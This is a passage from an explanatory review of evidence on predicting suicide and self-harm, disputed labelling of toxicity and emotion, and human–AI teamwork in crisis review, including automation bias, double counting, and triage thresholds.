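Shortening the time window makes prediction harder, because fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, using accuracy figures from earlier research. They estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide within a year, 660 within a week and 4,600 within a day. The last figure is a rough guess, since nobody has measured daily rates. But a reviewer reading a message at night is usually worried about that same night,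 and predictions over such a short period are the least reliable.

People can recognise a crisis without being able to predict its outcome. They are much more consistent at judging whether someone is describing a suicide plan than whether that person will die by suicide. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians who rated simulated chatbot conversations agreed with one another fairly well. Teismann and colleagues describe a "severity-based" approach that relies on this kind of judgement. The clinician asks how intense and persistent the person's suicidal thoughts are and how close the person is to acting, then responds to that, much as a doctor investigates chest pain without first predicting a heart attack.

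Some suicidal crises show no signs that other people could recognise. Teismann and colleagues report that roughly 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't disclose them, and that 11–17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

### Do statistical models do better?

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) compared clinical judgement with several kinds of statistical model. The study pooled 102 sets of predictions, covering 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. Its measure was the odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds among everyone else. The ratio was 4.7 for clinical judgement and 11.6 for machine learning.

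Machine learning's apparent advantage over clinicians wasn't statistically significant, and the plausible ranges overlapped widely (2.1 to 10.9 for clinicians and 6.0 to 22.3 for machine learning). The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy. The models were exploratory, meaning that researchers had fitted them to people whose outcomes were already known, and such models usually do worse on new patients. Some of the machine-learning studies counted visits instead of people, so one person who died could appear several times.

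In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the positive predictive value across all methods was 2.8%, meaning that about 34 of every 35 people flagged did not die by suicide.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 newer studies, most of which used health records. In the studies that followed groups of patients and predicted self-harm treated in hospital, pooled sensitivity was 46% and specificity 95%. For the example of 1,000 patients, those figures give the following results.

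| Judge | Patients who will self-harm | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (Woodford and colleagues) | 100 | 31 | 135 | 19% |
| Models (Spittal and colleagues) | 100 | 46 | 45 | 51% |
| Clinicians (Woodford and colleagues) | 10 | 3 | 149 | 2% |
| Models (Spittal and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The models perform better in both cases, though the table does not compare them with clinicians on equal terms. The clinicians were mostly judging people who had just self-harmed, so their patients shared the strongest known risk factor. Many of the models had the easier task of assessing general patients. Spittal and colleagues also judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Even so, it would be misleading to read the table as showing that clinicians and models did equally well.

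Models face the same limit as clinicians because self-harm is rare. When only 10 patients in 1,000 will self-harm, a specificity of 95% still produces about 50 false flags. Raising the threshold would remove some of these, but the model would miss more of the 10 who will self-harm. At the thresholds researchers usually choose, models already miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

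Large and colleagues doubt that better data would make suicide prediction more accurate. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. A biopsy will settle whether a middle-aged smoker who coughs blood has cancer, but whether a teenage smoker will get cancer decades later is partly a matter of luck. Since adding risk factors doesn't improve suicide prediction, they conclude that most of the uncertainty is aleatory. Suicide can depend on later events, such as a job loss or a chance phone call, that nobody can record in advance.

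This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Adding more items from the same sort of medical file might not help even if other information, such as what someone wrote last night, would. Corke and colleagues, whose team included Large, left open the possibility that machine learning could make better use of context. But even a big improvement would leave most flags wrong when the outcome is very rare.

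### Should services use the models?

In its 2022 guideline, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk tools, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. The committee worried mainly that services withhold care from people with low scores, and it knew of treatments available only to patients rated "high" risk. It also feared that a fixed label would lead staff to miss new dangers. NICE recommends that clinicians instead ask what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

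NICE had very little evidence for this advice. It looked for studies that compared patients' outcomes with and without risk assessment and found none. It instead used the two studies of different professions, which didn't meet its criteria and didn't test any statistical model. The committee relied mostly on its members' experience. It decided against calling for more research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

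Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE needed better evidence for such firm advice and should have considered the many published studies of how accurately models predict. They accept that denying care to people with low scores is a real danger, but point out that clinicians can also deny care without a tool, and nobody has tested which happens more. They also criticise NHS England for extending the advice to mental health patients in general in 2025 without a new review of the evidence. A 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treats the effect of prediction models as an open question. Seyedsalehi and Fazel want trials before hospitals adopt the models, and one is under way in the United States.

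Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) make their fuller case for the models in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. A model can give a probability instead of a category, so two patients just either side of a cut-off needn't receive completely different treatment. Those probabilities should be well calibrated, so that about 2% of the patients given a 2% risk have the predicted outcome. A low positive predictive value may be acceptable if the response is cheap and harmless. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care, which found that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls could be worth the cost even if only 0.8% of the people flagged would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy was 1.7%.

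Spittal and colleagues reply that an intervention can be cost-effective for the people a model flags without helping the people it misses. If a model's sensitivity is below 50%, it misses most of the people who will self-harm, so they don't get the phone call. Spittal and colleagues would offer proven aftercare to every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm.

Few models for predicting self-harm and suicide are ready for use. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, found 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of them on a separate group of patients. In those tests, five models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients well and gave realistic probabilities. The reviewers reasonably take this as evidence against blanket pessimism, but they also rated every study that developed a model as at high risk of bias.

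Researchers on both sides have a stake in this debate. Fazel helped develop some of the models under discussion. Navneet Kapur, a psychiatrist, co-wrote both studies that NICE used, as well as the reviews by Woodford and colleagues and by Spittal and colleagues.

The disagreement narrows when we consider what happens to people with low scores. If everyone gets good basic care and a high score adds a phone call, a false flag does little harm and a missed person is no worse off than before. If a low score takes care away, then by Spittal and colleagues' figures more than half of the people who will self-harm could lose it. NICE has good reason to oppose using scores to withhold care. Its case against using them to add care is much weaker, because without the tool clinicians must ration their time by impressions that are no more accurate. A hospital able to follow up every patient doesn't need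 a score, but a chatbot company with more than a billion users can't follow up with everyone.

### Anger, hate and toxicity

Researchers have no independent record of whether a comment is toxic, so they usually ask several people to label it and treat the majority view as the truth. Companies then train classifiers on these labels and count a classifier's answer as correct when it matches them.

People who label emotions in text often disagree. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky and colleagues at Google had people sort 58,000 Reddit comments into 27 emotions or "neutral". Three people read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. At least two people agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

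Some of this disagreement comes from labelling errors. In 2022 Surge AI, a company that sells labelling, rechecked 1,000 of the comments and judged about 30% of the labels to be wrong. The original labellers were native English speakers in India, and Surge AI blamed their unfamiliarity with American slang and culture. The company had an interest in finding errors, but it is hard to defend labelling a comment about aggressively telling a friend "I love you" as "anger".

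No amount of explanation would resolve other disagreements. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate more than 100,000 social media comments. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had themselves been harassed online were more likely to call a comment toxic. It would be odd to call all their judgments mistakes. Someone who has received threats may notice a menace that others miss, or may want a stricter rule, and it is reasonable to take both into account.

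Ratings also vary with labellers' politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked American labellers about their beliefs as well as their identities. Conservatives, and people who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. They were more likely to give that rating to posts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. A company that hires labellers without asking who they are therefore doesn't know the political mix behind its labels.

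To tell error from legitimate disagreement, a designer can ask whether more information would settle the matter. If one labeller thinks a word is an insult and another knows it is a greeting in the writer's dialect, the first is wrong and would probably admit it. Whether the man really means to kill his landlord is also a question of fact, even if nobody at the company can find out the answer. But two people might know everything about a joke, including who told it to whom, and still disagree about whether a website should carry it, because they weigh offence against free speech differently.

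A majority vote is a good way to cancel out careless mistakes, but when labellers disagree about values, it hides a choice about whose standard counts. It can also give the wrong answer to a question of fact, if four labellers who don't know the dialect outvote the one who does.

Professionals have the same problem. The clinicians who audited ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed. OpenAI couldn't say which side was right, or whether both were, without knowing what happened to real users after each kind of reply.

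### Reading faces

Most people believe they can see anger or fear in a face, so a video call might seem to give a reviewer much better evidence than text. In classic experiments that seemed to prove them right, researchers showed people posed photographs of faces and a short list of emotions, and people from many countries tended to match them in the same way.

Choosing from a list is easier than naming an emotion unaided, though, and people who pose an expression may not feel the emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on how faces move when people feel emotions. Adults scowled in less than a third of the cases in which they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A reviewer who treated scowling as the sign of anger would miss most angry people and mistake some people who were concentrating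 for angry ones.

People rely heavily on context when they think they are reading emotion from a face. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell the winners from the losers by the body, but not by the face alone.

However, there is evidence that faces carry information about what is going on. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to examine six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks. But the network had learned from human labels, so the study measured how expressions look to observers, not what the people in the videos felt. A pattern across millions of videos is also a poor guide to whether a particular caller is frightened.

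Of the judgements in this section, reading an emotion from a face alone is the weakest basis for a serious decision. It is usually possible to ask the person on the call how they feel, which is easier and more reliable.

### What makes people worse

Unfamiliar dialect has the clearest effect on judgements of anger and hate. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that labellers in widely used datasets disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the bias, and were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive. Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis found that people also judge emotions in faces and voices more accurately when the other person belongs to their own national, ethnic or regional group, and that the gap is smaller between groups with more contact.

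Racial bias causes more mistakes when people have to judge quickly. Payne (2001), in *Prejudice and Perception*, briefly showed people a Black or a white face and then a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. With no deadline they made few errors, although the face still affected how quickly they answered. A reviewer has more than half a second, but the experiment is a reason to worry about any system that rewards speed in judging whether somebody is dangerous.

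People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants search cluttered images for a target, as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers looking for a few real threats among thousands of harmless messages may have the same trouble, though reading a message is a different task from scanning an image.

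The evidence on fatigue is weaker than its fame suggests. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that the approval rate of Israeli parole boards fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then recovered after a meal break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. Tiredness surely affects reviewers, but employers can't use this study to estimate how much.

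### What helps

Giving people context they lack can quickly improve their judgment. When Sap, Card and colleagues told labellers that a tweet was probably in African American English, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. A note like this is easy to add to a screen, but assigning the message to someone who speaks the dialect would probably work better.

Clear rules make reviewers more consistent. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) had one group of people label hate speech using detailed instructions and another label it using their own opinions, and the group with instructions agreed with each other far more. Consistency helps users who want to know what the rules are, but it doesn't show that the rules are right, because reviewers can all apply the same bad definition of hate.

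Practice helps if people learn how they did. A 2012 meta-analysis by Blanch-Hartigan, Andrzejewski and Hill found that training improves accuracy in judging others, and that practice and feedback help more than instruction alone. Most reviewers lack that feedback. Someone who dismisses the landlord message will probably never hear whether the man calmed down, so ten years in the job may make her more confident without making her more accurate. A service could follow up a sample of closed cases and show reviewers the results, where it can do so without intruding on people's lives.

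No kind of training has made clinicians good at predicting suicide risk, and changing what they ask is more promising. Teismann and colleagues describe narrative interviews, which can take as little as ten minutes and in which patients explain in their own words how the crisis came about. In an initial study, suicidal thoughts fell more after a narrative interview than after a standard risk assessment. Patients are also reasonable judges of their own risk. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* reports that most risk scales did no better than a simple rating by the clinician or the patient, and some did considerably worse.

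In 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Doing so didn't make people more accurate about what others felt or wanted, though it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did make them more accurate.

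## Does a person working with a machine decide better than either alone?

If a reviewer and a classifier make different mistakes, each could catch the other's, and most human review is used in the hope that they will. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments, but mostly with medical images, fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds rather than messages from people in distress.

### What the experiments found

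Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Many included several versions of a task, which gave a total of 370 comparisons (effect sizes).

To compare such different tasks, the team converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

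g = (average score of the combination − average score it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. A small correction, left out here, stops small experiments from exaggerating the difference. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

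People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two. But a crisis service has to choose in advance, without the results that showed the experimenters which was stronger.

The average hides large differences between tasks.

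| Experiments in which | Comparisons | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People were better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| People chose an answer or gave a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text | 34 | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks could be chance, because there were so few of them, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the machine doing the routine parts. If so, tools that draft a reply would work better than tools that recommend a decision, though trials with counsellors are better evidence for crisis work than this average.

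The gap between the first two rows is larger. One set of experiments tested three tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. Two of the tasks gave opposite results. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If they are right, a reviewer who is worse than the classifier at recognising danger will also be bad at choosing which of its flags to dismiss.

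### Have better systems changed this?

The yearly averages in the meta-analysis rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, but an October 2026 update by the same researchers found that the problem persists with generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, though the combined result was still negative (g = −0.20) when the most unusual experiments were left out.

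Medical trials show the same pattern. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right kidney disease in their top three answers 37.2% of the time alone and 57.5% with AI support. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The paper compares this with two earlier trials. In one, by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not detectably help doctors, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than they did. The other, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested two ways of working with an AI. Doctors scored 85% with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

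*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an exception, in which people answered quiz questions in teams with AI systems. People working alone got slightly more than a third right. The teams got 81.7%, more than the score of about 75% they would have got by always picking the best AI on the team for each question. People who do poorly alone can therefore still improve a team's results, at least when they can compare several answers.

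*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original meta-analysis makes people look worse than they are. Its reanalysis of the 74 papers in that meta-analysis, first posted in December 2025, found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case, feedback they need to find out when the AI is reliable.

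The average g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 comparisons. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues criticize laboratory experiments for depriving people of feedback. Even if they are right, that isn't much comfort for crisis services, because reviewers of suicidal or threatening messages rarely get feedback either, so the studies without it match their job more closely.

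### Trusting the machine too much and too little

The best-known explanation for poor teamwork between people and machines is automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into commission errors, where a clinician follows bad advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where the clinician does nothing because the system raised no alarm. The paper's examples of harm come mostly from medicine because there is little direct evidence on psychologists.

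*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, and a real product that was wrong this often might soon lose its users' trust.

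Other studies find a weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a cut-off. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Bad advice therefore overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

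*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a reason for the variation. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. All four had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work, whereas five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. A trained counsellor may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the average participant, but a contractor who has to clear hundreds of cases in a shift has much the same incentive to hurry as the online workers.

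The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. If a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, she will confirm some flags because it is easier.

People also ignore good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the tone of book reviews. People whose first answer was wrong switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right, while those whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

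People may take in more of the advice than those figures suggest. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs how likely someone was to be over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimate. On average they moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation. They barely moved when it confirmed a strong belief, and moved most when it contradicted one. But a large change of belief doesn't necessarily change a decision. If a classifier's output raises a reviewer's estimate that a threat is real from 10% to 30%, the reviewer may still dismiss the case.

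The same person can trust a machine too much and doubt it too much, because both mistakes come from not being able to tell good advice from bad. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce excessive trust but increase excessive doubt. Observers may also find it hard to tell which mistake a reviewer is making. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied hospitals using an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs, and found that radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. This may be because they learned when the AI was right or because they stopped checking.

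Berger, Analytis and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by not showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. In simulations using the recorded answers, this method was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, and it depends on people being reasonably good at the task. On fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance, advice with an explanation sometimes worked better.

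### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one in ten of the people whose messages she reads are in danger, so the odds are 1:9. She reads "I can't do this any more" and judges that people in danger are four times as likely to write it as other people, which raises the odds to 4:9, or about 31%. Then she sees that the classifier has flagged the message. If the flag is also four times as likely for people in danger, and she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply by four again and reach 16:9, or 64%. But the classifier flagged the message because of the same sentence, so the flag adds no new evidence and her estimate should stay at about 31%.

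Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence of this mistake among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing them improved accuracy when the predictions were confident but reduced it when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

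In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the first error alone can't make advice harmful, because someone who moves too little towards good new evidence still ends up better off than someone who never saw it. The second error can make advice harmful, because counting the same evidence twice can push a person past the right answer. Given both errors, the researchers calculated that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

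Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out in theory when this matters. They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

Benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's own information − cost of combining the two badly

When the person and the AI draw on mostly different information, even someone who double counts the information they share gains from the advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves. With a large overlap, showing people the advice is never the best option, so either the person or the AI should decide alone. In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best.

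A reviewer at a chatbot company who reads the same transcript as the classifier has much of the same information. On this theory, showing her the risk score before she reads is poor design. A counsellor who can phone the person has information that the classifier lacks, so she has more to gain from seeing the score. Even then, the score may distract her from what she knows. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an experiment with radiologists, found that without AI, clinical history improved their judgments most where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's prediction, that relationship reversed.

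### Ten thousand conversations

In most of these experiments, a person judged every case. Large online services can't do that, so their reviewers see only what a classifier has flagged. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, and in 100 of them someone is in danger. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.8. Both have a specificity of 0.9.

1. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 true cases and 990 of the 9,900 others. Of its 1,080 flags, 8% are right.
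2. The reviewer reads the 1,080 flagged conversations. She confirms 72 of the 90 true cases and 99 of the 990 false ones. Of the 171 that she passes on, 42% are right.
3. She has dismissed 18 people who were in danger. With the ten whom the classifier missed, that makes 28.

Her review has made a flag about five times as trustworthy, but it has also nearly tripled the number of people missed. A reviewer who can only reject flags will always add to the number missed unless she never rejects a correct one. If her mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the two sensitivities multiply, so the combined sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.9 for the classifier alone.

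Overall accuracy is no help in deciding whether this is an improvement. Review cuts total errors from 1,000 to 127, but a system that flagged nobody would make only 100. It is more useful to weigh the false alarms removed against the extra people missed. The reviewer removes 891 false alarms and misses 18 more people, or about 50 false alarms removed for each extra person missed. If a flag sends police to someone's home, many people would accept that exchange. If it only adds a helpline number to the chat, the exchange would be terrible, and the service should skip the review.

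A service could also reduce false alarms without a reviewer by raising the classifier's threshold. If the classifier's scores follow one bell curve for people in danger and another of equal width for everyone else, a threshold that missed 28 people would leave about 236 false alarms. The reviewer leaves 99, so she improves on the classifier alone, provided her mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

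The reviewer's errors and the classifier's probably aren't independent. Her specificity of 0.9 is an average over all harmless conversations, but the only harmless ones she sees are those the classifier wrongly flagged. A song lyric about dying could easily mislead her too. The table shows what happens if both get the same conversations wrong, and what happens halfway between that and independence.

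| Arrangement | True cases passed on | False flags passed on | People missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |
| With reviewer, independent mistakes | 72 | 99 | 28 | 42% |
| With reviewer, halfway | 76 | about 545 | 24 | 12% |
| With reviewer, same blind spots | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7% |

In the last row, the reviewer removes no false alarms and still dismisses ten people in danger. She and the classifier together miss fewer people than they would if their mistakes were independent, but only because she would also have overlooked the ten people the classifier overlooked.

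Shared blind spots also reduce the value of having her read the 8,920 unflagged conversations. She would find eight of the ten people the classifier missed if her mistakes were independent of the classifier's, but none of them if she had the same blind spots.

Some evidence suggests that the cases that mislead an AI are also hard for people. In the tie-breaking scheme that Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. These people hadn't seen the AI's answer, so they weren't deferring to it.

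### When the right answer is disputed

Very few of these experiments involve emotion. The closest of the ten datasets were beer and book reviews that people classified as positive or negative, and these are very different from suicidal messages.

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. People and GPT-4o looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what the person was thinking or feeling. GPT-4o was more accurate than the individual human participants. But pooling answers from more people raised their accuracy from 70% to 100%, while pooling GPT-4o's answers raised its accuracy to only 90–93%, presumably because it repeated the same mistakes. Mixed groups of people and AI reached 100% on the original test and 95% on a multiracial version, and needed fewer members to do so. As in the tie-breaking scheme, participants answered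 without seeing anyone else's answers.

The result is encouraging, but the test has an answer key, and no such key exists for a frightened caller. The test's designers based the key partly on agreement among judges, and a large group is bound to do well at matching a consensus.

Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the tool suggested a wrong one. They also felt somewhat more confident with the tool, whether or not its suggestion was correct. Automation bias therefore seems to affect psychological judgments as well as the reading of scans and slides.

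Double counting should carry over too, since it depends on where the evidence comes from and not on its subject. People might discount advice about emotion more than advice about kidneys, because most of us feel qualified to judge whether somebody is angry, but that is a guess.

The meta-analyses' main comparison is the least certain to carry over to sensitive questions, because scoring decisions requires a right answer. Some sensitive questions have a workable one. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't find out what was wrong with every patient, so they averaged the opinions of five chest specialists and measured agreement with that average. A crisis service could do the same to judge whether a message describes a suicide plan, since clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study agreed fairly well about suicide-related conversations, though other studies have found much less agreement.

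To judge whether a person and a machine together are better at identifying hateful jokes, researchers first have to say whose standard they are using. If they take the majority of labellers as correct, a classifier trained on similar labels starts with an advantage. A reviewer who speaks the writer's dialect and rightly overrules the classifier will be marked wrong, and human involvement will appear to have made the decisions worse.

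### Comparisons nobody has made

The most useful missing experiment would give the same crisis conversations to counsellors alone, to a model alone and to counsellors working with the model. The chatbot audits had no human counsellors for comparison. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a copilot on a busy helpline in India, but it did not test the AI alone and relied mainly on what counsellors said about the copilot rather than what happened to clients.

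Services would also need to know how many people their classifiers miss, which means reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example above, staff would read about 890 of these for every person in danger they found. This takes a lot of staff time, but without it a service can measure how many of its flags are right and only guess at the classifier's sensitivity.

Two other experiments would need few resources. One would have some reviewers judge a message before they see the risk score and others after. Another would tell a random half of reviewers how their past cases turned out, which none of the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis did. For grief and identity, a fair test also needs to include the option of asking the affected person, which experiments on X-rays have no reason to include.

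## How does a system choose which cases a person sees?

Reviewers at a large service can read only a fraction of the cases it receives, so the service needs a rule for choosing which ones they see. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. For example, a telehealth company might send a patient's message to its crisis team whenever a classifier's estimated probability of an emergency is above 5%.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose missing a person in danger costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio matters for the threshold. If the probability of danger is p, leaving the message alone has an expected cost of 100p, and flagging it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when:

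p > 5 ÷ (5 + 100), or about 4.8%

The American telehealth company Cerebral chose its threshold by asking six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After some discussion, they settled on 20 (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023, *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*).

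A 4.8% threshold is only right if the scores are well calibrated. Cerebral's team looked for the cut-off with the lowest total penalty for errors on its own data and arrived at 1%. Swaminathan told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the clinical teams who use a model should choose the cut-off, rather than its builders. That seems right, though the six people Cerebral consulted apparently included no patients, who suffer when the model misses a case.

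Other services set the cut-off by how many people they can help. Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, considered giving intensive follow-up to the 5% of American veterans at highest predicted risk after leaving psychiatric hospital. That group would have included between 22% and 32% of those who died by suicide, depending on the period. This kind of cut-off keeps the workload predictable, but it doesn't depend on how much danger the first patient below it is in.

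Even with a fixed threshold, the workload can be hard to predict. According to *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, it also depends on how staff handle repeat alerts for the same patient and on how many alerts concern risks clinicians already know about.

### Ranking the queue

A threshold treats a 6% risk and a 60% risk alike if both are above it. A ranked queue puts the person at 60% first, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as people in more danger get higher scores.

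Ranking callers by risk doesn't add counsellors, so if conversations last about the same time at every risk level, the average wait doesn't change. Urgent callers wait less because everyone else waits more. Someone in danger whom the classifier scores too low will therefore tend to wait longer than under first come, first served. On a busy night, a stream of higher-scoring arrivals could keep that person waiting for hours. A service can prevent this by raising callers' priority the longer they wait.

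Sorting cases into a few groups is a compromise between a threshold and a full ranking. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes software for the ReachOut.com forum that labels each message green, amber, red or crisis. Other members can deal with green messages. Moderators should answer red and crisis messages as soon as possible. They can wait to see whether another member replies to an amber message, which gives the system an option besides sending it straight to a professional or to nobody.

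### Deferring when the machine is unsure

With deferral, the system decides the easy cases and refers the rest to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the classic rule in 1970. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and every referral a penalty of d, the machine should refer a case when its chance of being wrong is greater than d. With d at 0.1, a system predicting danger would decide when the probability of danger was below 10% or above 90%, and refer everything in between.

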